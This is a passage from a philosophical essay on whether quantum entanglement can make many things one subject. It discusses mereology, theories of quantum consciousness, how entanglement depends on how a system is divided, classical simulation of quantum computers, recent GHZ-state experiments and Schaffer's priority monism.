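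The individual qubits are in the same states in Φ⁺ as in Φ⁻, yet the pairs differ. This difference refutes composition as identity, the view that a whole just is its parts taken together, only if we also assume that the state of each part settles everything about the parts together. A defender of the view can reject that assumption and say that the two qubits jointly have the property that Φ⁺ describes, while a pair in Φ⁻ lacks it. The whole also has this property, because the whole is the two qubits. Composition as identity is then consistent with the example, but it does not support the idea that entanglement turns many things into one.

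### One object, two or three

Philosophers disagree about how many objects there are when two particles are entangled. Paul Humphreys holds that properties can fuse, so that a new property replaces the original ones, which stop existing. William Seager has applied a similar idea to experiences under the name "combinatorial infusion". On this view, an entangled pair would be what the first section called a fused whole. Schaffer instead treats entangled systems as prior wholes, which still have parts. Paul Teller proposed in 1986 that there are just two particles, which stand in a relation that does not follow from the properties of each. The relation "having opposite spin to" can hold when neither particle has a definite spin, so it does not follow from their individual spins in the way that "being taller than" follows from two people's heights.

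Näger and Strobach organise these proposals by asking which objects exist and which of them have the entangled state. They assume that the quantum state describes something real, and they arrive at six possibilities:

| What has the entangled state | Simpler version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| The whole | One whole without parts | A whole and two particles that are parts of it |
| The particles, as a relation between them | Two particles and no whole | Two particles and a whole |
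| The particles, as a property they have jointly | Two particles and no whole | Two particles and a whole |

The last row needs explaining. The molecules in a cup of water jointly have a temperature, which no single molecule has and which is not a relation between them. The temperature follows from the energies of the individual molecules, but an entangled state does not follow from any facts about the particles taken individually. Näger and Strobach's scheme does not specify which objects are more fundamental, so a whole with two particles as parts may be either a prior whole or an ordinary composite.

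Claudio Calosi, like Schaffer, holds that an entangled state requires a whole to have it. Näger (2021), in *The Mereological Problem of Entanglement*, disagrees and argues for two particles with a joint property and no whole. He first rules out relations. The relation "having opposite spin to" describes one well-known entangled state, the singlet, very well, because measurements along any direction give opposite results. But consider

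√0.2 |00⟩ + √0.8 |11⟩.

The results always match, but they are 11 four times as often as 00. Näger sees no reason why "having the same spin as" should favour one of the two ways of matching. The phrase does not fit Φ⁺ either, though Näger thinks it does, because the results for Φ⁺ match along two perpendicular directions and always differ along the third. So ordinary phrases are too crude to describe the relation. A defender of relations could say that the relation is whatever the full quantum state describes, including the unequal weights, and it is not clear why a relation could not be that specific.

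Näger next argues that the particles still exist while they are entangled. When two electrons are entangled, the equation for how their state changes contains the mass of each and the charge of each. The energy of their repulsion, for instance, is

V = *q*₁*q*₂ / (4πε₀ |*x*₁ − *x*₂|),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *x*₁ and *x*₂ the positions, and ε₀ a constant. The total charge *q*₁ + *q*₂ does not appear. Näger concludes that each charge belongs to its own particle, since a whole without parts could not have two separate charges. Someone who believes in extended simples, which can vary from place to place without having parts, may reject that last step. But it would be odd for two electrons to vanish into a single thing because their spins were entangled when their charges and masses go on working exactly as before. If anything fuses, it seems to be the spins and not the electrons.

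Finally, Näger argues against adding a whole. A whole would need a mass and a charge, but these would only duplicate those of the particles and would have no effects of their own. This is close to Merricks's argument against baseballs, but it has a gap that Merricks's does not. Even if the total charge does nothing, the entangled state affects what happens, since it lets the players win 85% of their games. A whole might therefore be needed to have that state. Näger replies that the particles can have it jointly, so no further object is necessary.

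If he is right, an entangled pair would be two things that share one state, and no more a single individual than soldiers who jointly besiege a castle. The equations are the same in all six versions, so physics does not force this conclusion. But they are also the same if the pair forms a whole, so entanglement alone does not provide the single fundamental individual that the strict view needs. McKenzie and Muller (2016) go further and propose a different physical test, on which particles make up an object when they are in a bound state, meaning roughly that they lack the energy to escape one another. A hydrogen atom passes this test, but two entangled photons flying apart do not.

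### From one state to one subject

An experience has parts of some kind, such as a colour, a shape and a thought about them, but Porter thinks that these are not arranged in space as neurons are. An experience therefore cannot be identical with something made of spatially arranged parts. If it is still physical, physics must contain something whose complexity is not spatial, and according to Porter the only known example is entanglement. He calls the entangled wholes "monads", after Leibniz's word for true unities. Most would be very simple, and a conscious self would be a rare and extremely complex one.

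One critic objected that the same reasoning applies to symphonies, which also have parts that are not spatial, yet nobody concludes that they need new physics. Porter replied that "symphony" is ambiguous. A performance is made of events in space and time, a score is an abstract pattern, and what a listener hears is itself an experience, so it cannot be an independent example. This is a fair reply, but the objection does not depend on symphonies. An object can have features that are not arranged in space even though it consists entirely of things that are. The two combined motions of the connected pendulums in the previous section are not located at either pendulum, but what the pendulums do fully determines them. An experience might likewise have no spatial parts *as an experience* and still consist of activity in neurons. Porter rejects this because he thinks that such activity could at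 most mirror the structure of an experience, not be the experience. That is a separate argument, about whether colours as we experience them could be anything in current physics, and entanglement does not obviously help with it, since the state Φ⁺ does not contain red any more than a pattern of firing neurons does.

In *Can quantum physics help solve the hard problem of consciousness?* (2018), the physicist Christoph Simon compares experience to an entangled system. Experience, he writes, is "complex, yet unified", while a classical system can always be analysed into parts. An entangled system is also complex and unified, because the whole has a definite state and its parts do not. He presents this resemblance as a reason to investigate a connection, not as proof of one.

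Christoph Simon also thinks that not every entangled state should count as an experience. Superposing Φ⁺ with another entangled state, Ψ⁻ = (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2, gives (Φ⁺ + Ψ⁻)/√2, which is also entangled. If every entangled state were an experience, this one would be a third experience. But measuring which of the two original states the pair is in would give Φ⁺ half the time and Ψ⁻ half the time, which suggests a mixture of two possible experiences instead. Simon suggests that only certain entangled states correspond to definite experiences. That avoids the problem, but a further law would have to select those states, and entanglement would no longer be enough for a subject.

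Georgiev (2023) proposes in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* that there is one mind for each pure state that does not factorise into separate states. On this rule, two qubits in a product state are two minds, and two entangled qubits are one. The rule has an advantage over the accounts of bodies and brains in earlier sections, because it does not produce billions of overlapping candidates. If the qubits are given and their joint state is pure, there is exactly one way to divide them into the smallest groups that have states of their own. For example, four qubits might form two entangled pairs, which would be two minds. The rule also avoids an arbitrary threshold between one mind and two, because the boundary is where the entanglement is exactly zero.

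But the rule does not care how much entanglement there is. In the state

√0.999999 |00⟩ + √0.000001 |11⟩,

each qubit has an entropy of only about 0.00002 bits, and hardly any experiment could distinguish the pair from two separate qubits. By Georgiev's rule it is a single mind all the same. In his own model of interacting electrons, two minds would become one as soon as the interaction began and would separate again for a single instant at ω*t* = π/2. Interactions with particles outside the pair would spread the entanglement further, so the rule threatens to produce very large minds.

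Georgiev supports the rule with an example about free will, which he measures by how unpredictable an agent's choices are. By this measure, two separate qubits with even odds have two bits of free will in total. Two maximally entangled qubits have only one bit, because the result for one fixes the result for the other, and Georgiev infers that only the pair as a whole chooses. But the lower total reflects correlation, which classical systems can also have. Two perfectly correlated classical bits also give one bit in total, and Georgiev does not think that they have a single mind.

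In *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, Georgiev (2025) connects one state with one subject by assuming that conscious experiences are identical to quantum state vectors. If so, something without a state vector of its own has no mind of its own. Functionalists instead identify minds with causal organisations, and if they are right, one organisation makes one mind. We cannot tell from the unity of experience which identification is correct.

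Gambini and Pullin are panprotopsychists, who hold that physical things have an inner aspect that is not yet consciousness but can give rise to it. In their view, any quantum system in a definite state is a "proto-subject", which exists from the event that prepares the state to the event that the state produces. Two proto-subjects remain separate if they do not interact, but if they interact and become entangled, they lose their individuality and a single new one replaces them.

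This would avoid James's objection to the mind-stuff theory. James's hundred feelings remained what they were, so a feeling of the whole had to be an additional feeling. In Gambini and Pullin's proposal, the small subjects cease to exist, so the larger subject does not have to be a sum of them. Entanglement is also a physical candidate for Goff's unknown bonding relation. It is more selective than distance, but still not very selective. Gambini and Pullin point out that entanglement is normal among things that have interacted, and that the electrons in any atom with more than one electron are entangled. A helium atom would therefore already contain a merged subject. And because the merger replaces the small subjects instead of combining them, it does not explain why the new subject has its particular experience. To explain that, Gambini and Pullin would need laws that connect entangled states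 with experiences.

Gambini adds, in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), that the argument works whether quantum states are real or only represent an observer's knowledge. This is hard to accept, because if a state represents knowledge, two people with different information can correctly assign different states to the same pair of particles, and one might use a product state while the other does not. The number of subjects in the pair cannot depend on who assigns the state. The merger of two states into one is therefore evidence that two subjects have merged only if the states belong to the particles themselves.

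### Entangled relative to what?

All of these proposals start from a given division of the system into parts, but the mathematics does not determine that division. Two qubits have a four-dimensional state space, and there are infinitely many ways to treat that space as the joint space of two qubits. The same state can be entangled under one division and a product state under another.

The standard example uses the four Bell states, which are Φ⁺, Φ⁻ and two more:

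```
state                     values     sign     parity  phase
Φ⁺ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2     same       plus       0       0
Φ⁻ = (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2     same       minus      0       1
Ψ⁺ = (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2     different  plus       1       0
Ψ⁻ = (|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2     different  minus      1       1
```

The answer to "same or different?" is the parity, and the answer to "plus or minus?" is the phase. Each has two possible values, they can vary independently, and together they identify every Bell state, so mathematically they are two qubits. Relative to these qubits, all four Bell states, the most entangled states that two particles can have, are product states. Φ⁺, for example, is "parity 0, phase 0".

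The reverse happens too. If the first particle is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the second is in |0⟩, the particles are not entangled. In terms of parity and phase, the same state is

(|0⟩|+⟩ + |1⟩|−⟩)/√2,

where the first symbol in each term gives the parity and |±⟩ = (|0⟩ ± |1⟩)/√2 describes the phase. This is maximally entangled. By Georgiev's rule, the particles are two minds, while the parity and the phase are one.

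Zanardi concluded in *Virtual Quantum Subsystems* that, without a further physical assumption, "no partition has an ontologically superior status". Harshman and Ranade (2011) proved in *Observables Can Be Tailored to Make Any Pure State Entangled (or Not)* that, if a system's number of dimensions is not prime, then for any known pure state the system can be divided so that the state has no entanglement, maximum entanglement, or any amount in between. The system does not need parts in the ordinary sense. The four lowest energy levels of a single vibrating particle form a four-dimensional space, like that of two qubits, so one can describe the particle in its lowest level as a maximally entangled pair of qubits.

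We also cannot find the true parts by combining all the divisions. Cutting a cake into left and right halves, and then into front and back halves, gives four quarters that respect both cuts. The division into particles and the division into parity and phase cannot be combined into a finer division in this way, because a qubit is too small to divide. Pasqualini and Fortin (2026) prove more generally, in *Towards a Tensor Product Structure-Grounded Mereology*, that the possible divisions of a quantum system lack the orderly structure of ordinary partitions.

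A natural reply is that most of these divisions are mathematical tricks. The two particles can be in different cities, and someone in one city can measure or push only the particle there, but parity is not located in either city. The difference also shows up in physical processes. A magnetic pulse that flips the first particle acts on that particle alone. Described in terms of parity and phase, the same pulse acts on both parity and phase, since it flips the parity and also reverses the sign of the state if the phase is "minus". Harshman and Ranade agree that when the subsystems are in separate regions of space, the mathematical division matches the spatial one. *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems* (2018) points out that entanglement is completely relative only for someone with complete control over the system, which nobody has outside small laboratory systems.

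This reply works well for engineering. Zanardi himself says that the relevant division is the one whose parts we can separately control and measure. But it would be strange if the number of subjects in a box depended on the laboratory's equipment. Defenders of quantum subjects need a division that exists whether or not anyone can access the parts, and they can appeal to location or to the forces involved.

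Location and dynamics do not always favour the same division, even in a hydrogen atom. Location suggests dividing the atom into a proton and an electron, which are highly entangled in the atom's states of definite energy. But physicists usually describe the atom by the motion of its centre of mass and the motion of the electron relative to the proton. Without outside forces, these two motions do not affect each other, so the dynamics favours this division, and Harshman and Ranade note that the same energy states are then not entangled. Anyone who wants to know whether a hydrogen atom is one subject or two has to choose between these divisions. Christoph Simon faces a similar problem when he suggests that consciousness involves entangled spins. Electrons have no known parts, but an atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which consist of quarks, so it is unclear which of these should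 count as the units.

The reply from location also fits some views of the entangled pair better than others. On this reply, the two particles are the real parts. A prior whole can have real parts as long as they depend on it, but a fused whole has none. If the particles have stopped existing, the pair is a single system with a four-dimensional state space, in a definite pure state. The same is true of a pair in a product state if we treat it as a single system. Entanglement distinguishes the two cases only because there are parts that could have had states of their own and do not. Someone who believes in fusion could appeal to the regions of space that the whole occupies, but would then have to explain why those regions are not its parts.

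Parity and phase also raise a difficulty about the contents of experience. Suppose Φ⁺ were a tiny experience of a colour and a sound, each of which could change without the other. If the colour corresponds to the parity and the sound to the phase, both are definite, as the red book and the birdsong are for the person who perceives them, but the state is a product relative to that division. If the colour instead corresponds to the first particle and the sound to the second, the state is entangled, but neither the colour nor the sound is definite. In general, if two contents are definite, can vary independently and together make up the whole state, then the state is a product relative to the division between them. Entanglement therefore relates the parts of the system in different places rather than the contents, and a defender would have to explain why that should make a colour and a sound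 belong to one experience.

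## A quantum computer and a classical machine that gives the same answers

A quantum computer can put many qubits into one entangled state, so it is an obvious candidate for a subject if subjects are entangled wholes. Yet a classical computer, whose bits form only a list, can in principle give the same answers. Measuring the qubits gives partly random results, so "the same answers" means that both machines produce each possible string of 0s and 1s with the same probability.

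The most direct way to imitate *n* qubits is to store their whole state. It consists of 2ⁿ complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of 0s and 1s. At the usual high precision an amplitude takes 16 bytes, so the state takes

16 × 2ⁿ bytes.

Storing the amplitudes for 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. For 50 qubits it takes about 18 petabytes, roughly a million times as much. When the quantum computer applies a gate to one qubit, the simulator groups the amplitudes into pairs and recalculates each pair. For a gate on two qubits, it uses groups of four. At the end, it squares the magnitude of each amplitude to get the probabilities and uses a random number generator to pick a result.

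De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, carried out the first full simulation of 50 qubits. Their machine, JUPITER, had only an eighth of the usable memory they needed, so they compressed each amplitude to two bytes, which generally loses some precision. With eight bytes per amplitude, the same amount of memory holds only 48 qubits, according to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026).

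Larger simulations use shortcuts. If the qubits are only slightly entangled, for example, a simulator can store small connected pieces instead of the whole state. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer*, reports a detailed simulation of 104 qubits running one method of error correction. Storing their full state would take about 3 × 10³² bytes, so the program must have exploited some special structure in the computation. Random circuits offer little such structure, and Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025), in *Helios*, found that their 98-qubit computer operates well beyond the reach of classical simulation on them. A classical machine that gives the same answers as Helios on those circuits is therefore still hypothetical.

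### Highly entangled and easy to simulate

It would be natural to conclude that a large entangled whole is powerful because it is a whole. The GHZ state, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, is a counterexample. It extends Φ⁺ to any number of qubits:

(|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2.

In a GHZ state, all the qubits are entangled together, but a classical computer can simulate the state efficiently. This follows from the Gottesman–Knill theorem, which covers circuits that start with every qubit at 0, use only a limited set of operations called Clifford gates, and end by measuring whether each qubit is 0 or 1. Two kinds of Clifford gate are enough to make a GHZ state. A Hadamard gate turns the first qubit's |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and controlled-NOT gates, each of which flips one qubit if another is 1, then entangle the other qubits with the first.

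Instead of amplitudes, the simulator keeps a list of operations that would leave the state unchanged. Let X stand for flipping a qubit, Z for reversing the sign of its |1⟩, and I for doing nothing. Three qubits that are all 0 are unchanged by a Z on any of them, and each gate updates the list by a simple rule:

```
start                        Z I I    I Z I    I I Z
Hadamard on qubit 1          X I I    I Z I    I I Z
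controlled-NOT, 1 to 2       X X I    Z Z I    I I Z
controlled-NOT, 2 to 3       X X X    Z Z I    I Z Z
```

The last line describes the three-qubit GHZ state completely. ZZI means the first two qubits match, and IZZ means the last two do. XXX means that flipping all three leaves the state unchanged, which would be false if the plus sign in the state were a minus. For 120 qubits, the list takes less than 4 kilobytes, while the amplitudes would take about 2 × 10³⁷ bytes. The answers are even easier to imitate. If someone measures whether each qubit is 0 or 1, the classical machine can toss a single coin to choose between reporting 120 zeros and 120 ones.

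Being one quantum whole is therefore different from having greater computing power. The extra power doesn't come from adding entanglement either. Adding the T gate to the Clifford gates lets engineers run any quantum computation, including those that nobody knows how to simulate efficiently, but the T gate acts on a single qubit and so can't increase that qubit's entanglement with the others. Computations with little entanglement are easy to simulate, but so are some with a lot.

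### The largest entangled states so far

In October 2025 a team at IBM announced a GHZ state of 120 superconducting qubits, 45 more than the previous record (Javadi-Abhari, Martiel and colleagues, *Big cats*, 2025). They put one qubit into a superposition and spread the entanglement outwards through its neighbours. They used eight additional qubits to check whether pairs that should match did, and kept only the 28% of runs that passed every check.

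Nobody could verify such a state by measuring all its amplitudes. The team instead estimated its fidelity, the probability that the qubits would pass a test for being in the ideal GHZ state. The fidelity is

F = ½(P + C),

where P is the probability that all the qubits agree, and C measures whether "all 0" and "all 1" are joined in a superposition with the right sign. If a coin toss simply sets every qubit to 0 or every qubit to 1, then P = 1 and C = 0, so F = ½. The same limit applies to any state in which some group of qubits is not entangled with the rest, and to any mixture of such states. A fidelity above ½ therefore shows that all the qubits are entangled together.

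To estimate F, the team randomly picked operations, such as XXX and ZZI, that should leave the state unchanged, and measured how close each came to doing so. After correcting for errors in reading the qubits, they found a fidelity of 0.56 ± 0.03. They also made a 100-qubit state and estimated its fidelity as 0.55 by this method and 0.54 by measuring P and C separately.

This is good evidence of entanglement but weaker evidence of a single individual. The fidelity describes many runs together, so it shows only that at least some of the accepted runs entangled all 120 qubits. In addition, Georgiev's rule assigns one mind to one *pure* state, and the qubits have no pure state of their own once noise entangles them with their surroundings.

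Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, produced a cleaner state on Helios, a GHZ state of 94 qubits with a fidelity of about 95%. These are "logical" qubits, which the team encoded jointly in 96 ions so that errors could be detected. The encoding makes it unclear how many wholes there are:

| State of the 94 logical qubits | Wholes, counting by logical qubits | Wholes, counting by ions |
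|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 94 | 1, a GHZ state of all 96 ions |
| GHZ state | 1 | 2, a GHZ state of 94 ions and a separate entangled pair |

The difficulty that parity and phase raised for two qubits also arises in a working computer. The ions have a better claim than the logical qubits to be the real units, since the ions are separate particles and the logical qubits are a way of using them. But if the ions are the units, the computer contains its largest entangled whole when none of the logical qubits are entangled with one another.

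The 120-qubit result required expert tuning. In *Cross-Platform Benchmarking of GHZ-State Generation in Quantum Processors via Cloud Services*, Hernández, Aseguinolaza and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial processors as an ordinary customer would use them. The largest GHZ state whose results were even compatible with a fidelity of ½ had 27 qubits. Ivanov, Herrmann and Nascimento (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Experimental Benchmarking of a 256-Qubit Room-Temperature NV-Diamond Quantum Processor*. They report a diamond processor with 256 qubits and a GHZ state with a fidelity of about 99.9%. They work with the company that makes the processor, and the company keeps secret how the qubits interact. Earlier experiments with diamond had entangled up to seven qubits, so other groups will need to check the claim before it deserves much confidence.

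Even in the best cases, the entangled whole is not the computer. The experiment in *Meter-scale quantum interconnects between large quantum processors* (2026) spread one six-qubit GHZ state over two separate modules, with three qubits on each. The IBM team disentangled one qubit from the others early in the run, to protect it from noise, and entangled it again at the end. If the entangled qubits were an individual, it would have lost a member and regained it during the run. The electronics that control the qubits and record the answers were never part of the entangled whole.

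### Does unity do anything?

Suppose a quantum computer and a classical simulator print results with the same probabilities. If entanglement is what makes many things one, only the quantum computer contains a large individual, and nobody could tell from the printouts which machine that was. One of Porter's critics concluded that consciousness would then be a by-product with no effects, since a classical machine could do everything a conscious quantum system does.

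Porter replied that a simulation can copy a whole's causal role without being a whole, because many small individuals, interacting in the right way, can together imitate one large individual. This answers the charge that the whole is idle. The entangled state produces the quantum computer's answers, even though a simulator can produce the same answers from a long list of stored numbers. Similarly, a petrol engine still drives its car even though an electric car can go equally fast.

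The same situation arises for almost every theory of consciousness. Two machines can give the same answers by different steps, and a functionalist who cares about a system's inner organisation may say that only one is conscious. An extreme case is a table that lists a person's response to every possible conversation. Only someone who thinks a mind is nothing more than outward behaviour must treat the table and the person alike.

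Entanglement can also make a visible difference if the answers come from different places. One classical computer can calculate both players' replies in the game from the previous section and win as often as players who share an entangled pair, but two classical computers in separate rooms, with no signal between them, cannot. A classical simulator is therefore equivalent to the quantum computer only if it can bring all the inputs together before it answers. On Näger's view, entanglement makes this difference without making the particles one individual.

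A more serious problem concerns evidence. In the 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson holds that a classical computer could simulate the laws of physics to any precision. If so, it could simulate a person whose brain contained a conscious quantum whole. The simulated person would insist that their experience was unified, and on Porter's view they would be wrong. The critic asked why, in that case, Porter believed he was one of the conscious ones. Porter replied that this was like asking why you think you exist when books contain fictional characters.

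That seems right about one's own case, where the evidence is the experience itself and not what one says about it. But it does not help with other people, because no conversation could reveal whether the speaker was a unified subject. It also leaves a puzzle about why people talk about unity at all. We could fully explain the simulated person's words without mentioning a large individual, so it is less obvious that we need one to explain our own.

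The philosopher David Pearce has tried to give unity an observable function. In *Quantum computing*, Pearce (2010) took the unity of perception as a sign that the brain is a quantum computer, and predicted that digital computers would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. Classical computers have since learned to recognise objects in moving scenes and drive cars through traffic, which counts heavily against the prediction. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, the slides for a talk in May 2026, Pearce expects classical machines to become "quasi-superintelligences" but still denies that they could be minds. A quantum whole might nevertheless do some tasks faster or with less energy, and evolution could favour it for that reason. However, the GHZ state shows that unity alone would not provide such an advantage.

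### Could the quantum computer be a subject?

Porter thinks a system must have rich enough internal entanglement to be conscious, and that any system that has it is at least potentially conscious. He expects some minimum complexity to be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. He has not said how to measure richness. By number of qubits, the 120-qubit GHZ state is the richest state described above, but it has a very short description, and discarding any one of its qubits destroys the entanglement among the rest. The states Helios produces with random circuits are far more intricate. But if richness meant being hard to simulate, whether a system was conscious would depend on a fact about classical algorithms, which is hard to believe.

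Porter's critic also imagined a classical simulation of a brain that feeds its internal states into a box of entangled particles but is unaffected by anything in the box, and asked whether the simulation would become conscious. Porter answered that it would take a finished theory to determine whether the box contained a large enough whole. On his view, however, any subject would be in the box, and the simulation would keep talking about its experiences without that subject influencing it.

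In 2010 Pearce thought that artificial quantum computers might have kinds of unified consciousness unknown in living things. In the 2026 slides, he asks whether non-biological quantum computers could support minds that feel pleasure and pain, and answers "Maybe. But probably not." He may have become more doubtful, but the two questions also differ, since a machine could have unified experiences that were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

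Heaney (2026), in *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer*, explores what such a mind would be like if it existed, and explicitly does not claim that quantum computers are conscious. Heaney starts from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised modules, such as those for speech and planning. Broadcasting means copying, and quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state. Heaney therefore replaces it with entanglement. In the state

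(|00…0⟩ + *e*^(*iφ*)|11…1⟩)/√2,

the phase *φ* belongs to all the qubits together, and no smaller group of them carries any trace of it. Heaney calls information of this kind globally available, because operations on the whole system can make use of it.

In a brain, the speech module can use broadcast information by itself, which is why a person can report it. The replacement loses this feature, which matters to the original theory, because no module in Heaney's model can determine the phase by itself. The system's memory also holds no record that it could retrieve, only correlations that affect what happens next. Such a system might have phenomenal unity, but it would have hardly any of the access unity that Bayne and Chalmers distinguish from it.

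### Whether a mind has to leave traces

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson suggests instead that a conscious system must do more than compute. It must continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records that nothing can undo. This involves decoherence, the spread of a system's entanglement into its surroundings. Aaronson does not claim to know that the suggestion is correct, but recommends it because it would remove several puzzles.

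One puzzle arises because quantum computers often perform a series of steps and then reverse them, to clear away intermediate results that would spoil the rest of the computation. If the steps simulate your brain, does the simulated brain have its experiences only once, a second time during the reversal, or not at all, since the two halves together change nothing? In another puzzle, a quantum computer gets the simulated brain's answer to a question even though the total probability that the simulation runs is tiny, and it is unclear whether anyone is conscious. If consciousness requires irreversible decoherence, nobody in the simulation is conscious in either case, because the computer must protect the simulation from decoherence to do these things.

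Aaronson also tells a story, which he credits to the physicist John Preskill, about an intelligent quantum computer that has just factored a huge number. When people ask whether it felt itself split into parallel copies, it replies that it might have known before but can't remember. The joke is accurate, because a record of which path the computer took would have prevented the paths from interfering, and the computation would have failed.

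If Aaronson's condition is correct, neither machine in this comparison is conscious. An ordinary computer causes decoherence all the time, but engineers can describe it completely in terms of bits and treat everything below that level as noise, so they can copy it and predict what it will do. Aaronson thinks a conscious system may have no such description, and that it is an open question whether a brain has one.

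It is unclear how irreversible the records have to be. After the talk was published, one commenter imagined a quantum computer that becomes conscious because photons escape from it. A distant mirror could send them back, and it seems absurd that the mirror's position should determine whether the computer is conscious. Aaronson had already said that a single photon would not matter and that decoherence is not sufficient for consciousness. He also admitted that, strictly, one might have to look billions of years ahead to know whether something was irreversible. He speculates that irreversibility holds in our universe because the evidence of what we do travels away at the speed of light and can never be brought back.

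To correct errors, a real quantum computer repeatedly measures some of its qubits, and each measurement leaves an irreversible record. If the correction works, these records contain information about the errors but none about the computation. The machine as a whole therefore takes part in irreversible processes, while the encoded state stays isolated from them. Aaronson's verdict depends on whether the mind is supposed to be the whole machine or the encoded state.

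For a defender of entangled subjects, the subject has to be the encoded state or the particles that carry it. The isolation that gives this candidate a definite state of its own also disqualifies it for Aaronson. Once it leaves irreversible traces, it becomes entangled with its surroundings, and the definite state belongs to a larger system that includes them. Anyone who required both a definite state and irreversible traces would have to look for the subject in that larger system, which keeps growing as the traces spread.

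## The whole universe: the problem of too much unity

Three qubits are enough to show how an entangled system grows when it leaves traces. Let two qubits be in the state Φ⁺ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and let a third qubit, in the state |0⟩, interact with the second. If the interaction flips the third qubit whenever the second is 1, the result is

(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2.

The entropies show what has changed:

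| | The original pair | The third qubit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interaction | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After the interaction | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The trio has a definite state, but the pair no longer has one of its own. Taken alone, the pair behaves exactly like two coin-tossed bits. Sideways measurements of the two spins used to match every time, but now they match only half the time.

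If the same interaction happens again, the third qubit returns to |0⟩ and the pair returns to Φ⁺. That could not happen if, between the two interactions, the pair had been either 00 or 11 without anyone knowing which.

Decoherence is this process on a larger scale, with air molecules and light in place of the third qubit. Each of them usually picks up only a faint trace of the pair's state. Suppose that the surroundings end up in one state if the pair is 00 and in another if it is 11, and let *r* be the overlap between those two states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement could always tell them apart. The probability that the sideways results match is then

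½(1 + *r*).

One particle that hardly reacts might give *r* = 0.99 and a probability of 99.5%. The overlaps multiply, so a thousand such particles give *r* = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and a probability of 50.002%. The entanglement within the pair fades gradually, but the pair loses its definite state as soon as *r* is less than 1, because its entropy is then above zero. To restore the pair, someone would have to reverse its effect on every particle.

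Some interactions produce no entanglement. If the second qubit had definitely been 1, for example, the third would have flipped without becoming entangled with it. But entanglement arises so easily that *Realism and Objectivism in Quantum Mechanics* (2012) questions whether isolated systems exist at all.

### One entangled cosmos

Schaffer takes this growth to its limit. He defends priority monism, the view that the universe has parts, such as planets and particles, and that they all depend on the whole. His argument from quantum mechanics, roughly as Calosi restates it in *Quantum monism* (2017), has six steps:

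1. The universe is in an entangled state.
2. A system in an entangled state is more fundamental than its parts.
3. So the universe is more fundamental than its parts.
4. Everything else is part of the universe, so the universe depends on nothing else.
5. No two fundamental things overlap.
6. So the universe is the only fundamental thing.

Schaffer gives two reasons for the first step. First, if everything interacted in the Big Bang, everything became entangled then. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change as long as they do not collapse, almost certainly preserves that entanglement and tends to spread it. Second, unentangled states are so rare that a state picked at random has zero probability of being one. This reason is weaker, because nobody picked the universe's state at random. The first reason depends on what happened very early in the universe, and Schaffer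 concedes that if some regions never interacted, there might be several vast entangled bubbles. Everything we encounter would still be in our bubble, so this would not make a person a separate whole.

Schaffer's definition of entanglement is slightly too weak for his argument. He counts a system as entangled if its state does not break up into separate states of *all* its components. Two qubits in the state Φ⁺ and a third, independent qubit together meet this definition, even though they divide into a pair and a single qubit. *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming* (2013) makes a similar point, that an entangled pair may be a separable part of the universe. Schaffer's argument needs a universe that does not break up into independent groups of any size. His two reasons also support this stronger claim.

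The second step assumes that a list of fundamental things must be complete, meaning that anyone who copied everything on it, along with the fundamental relations among the items, would have copied the whole world. Copying each member of an entangled pair separately does not guarantee a copy of the pair, as Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ illustrate, but copying the pair also reproduces the states of both members. The fifth step prevents the list from covering any part of the world twice.

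Schaffer also has an argument that does not require the actual universe to be entangled. He says a universe could have properties that its parts do not fix, and that such a universe would be more fundamental than its parts. Monism and pluralism, the view that the parts come first, are claims about how wholes and parts are related in general, so whichever is true is true of every possible universe. Since pluralism would be false of the universe Schaffer describes, it is false of ours too. This argument works only if every possible universe fixes the properties of its parts. Otherwise, a pluralist could use the same reasoning against monism. Schaffer thinks that fixing a whole always fixes its parts, but Calosi points out that some versions of quantum mechanics allow exceptions. In these versions, a table could be green-at-its-left-side although its left side was not green. Few people will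 want to believe this, but it means that Schaffer's principle does not hold on every interpretation of quantum mechanics.

### Ways to avoid the conclusion

A pluralist can keep the list of particles complete by adding entanglement as a relation among them, as Paul Teller did. Schaffer objects that quantum field theory may not have any particles to relate. The number of particles can be indefinite, and an accelerating observer detects particles where an observer in steady motion finds a vacuum. He also objects that a silver atom can have the same spin as a single electron. If the atom's spin were a relation among its parts, it would be a different property from the electron's, since an electron has no known parts. Näger's view, that particles have some properties jointly, avoids this second objection, because "they have spin ½" could be true of any number of things. The first objection is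 more serious if particles are the basic things, but a pluralist could choose regions of space instead.

Calosi and Morganti propose in *Interpreting Quantum Entanglement* that entangled particles depend on one another. Schaffer rules this out by assuming that dependence runs in only one direction. If Calosi and Morganti are right, an entangled particle is not fundamental, since it depends on its partner, and there need not be a fundamental whole either.

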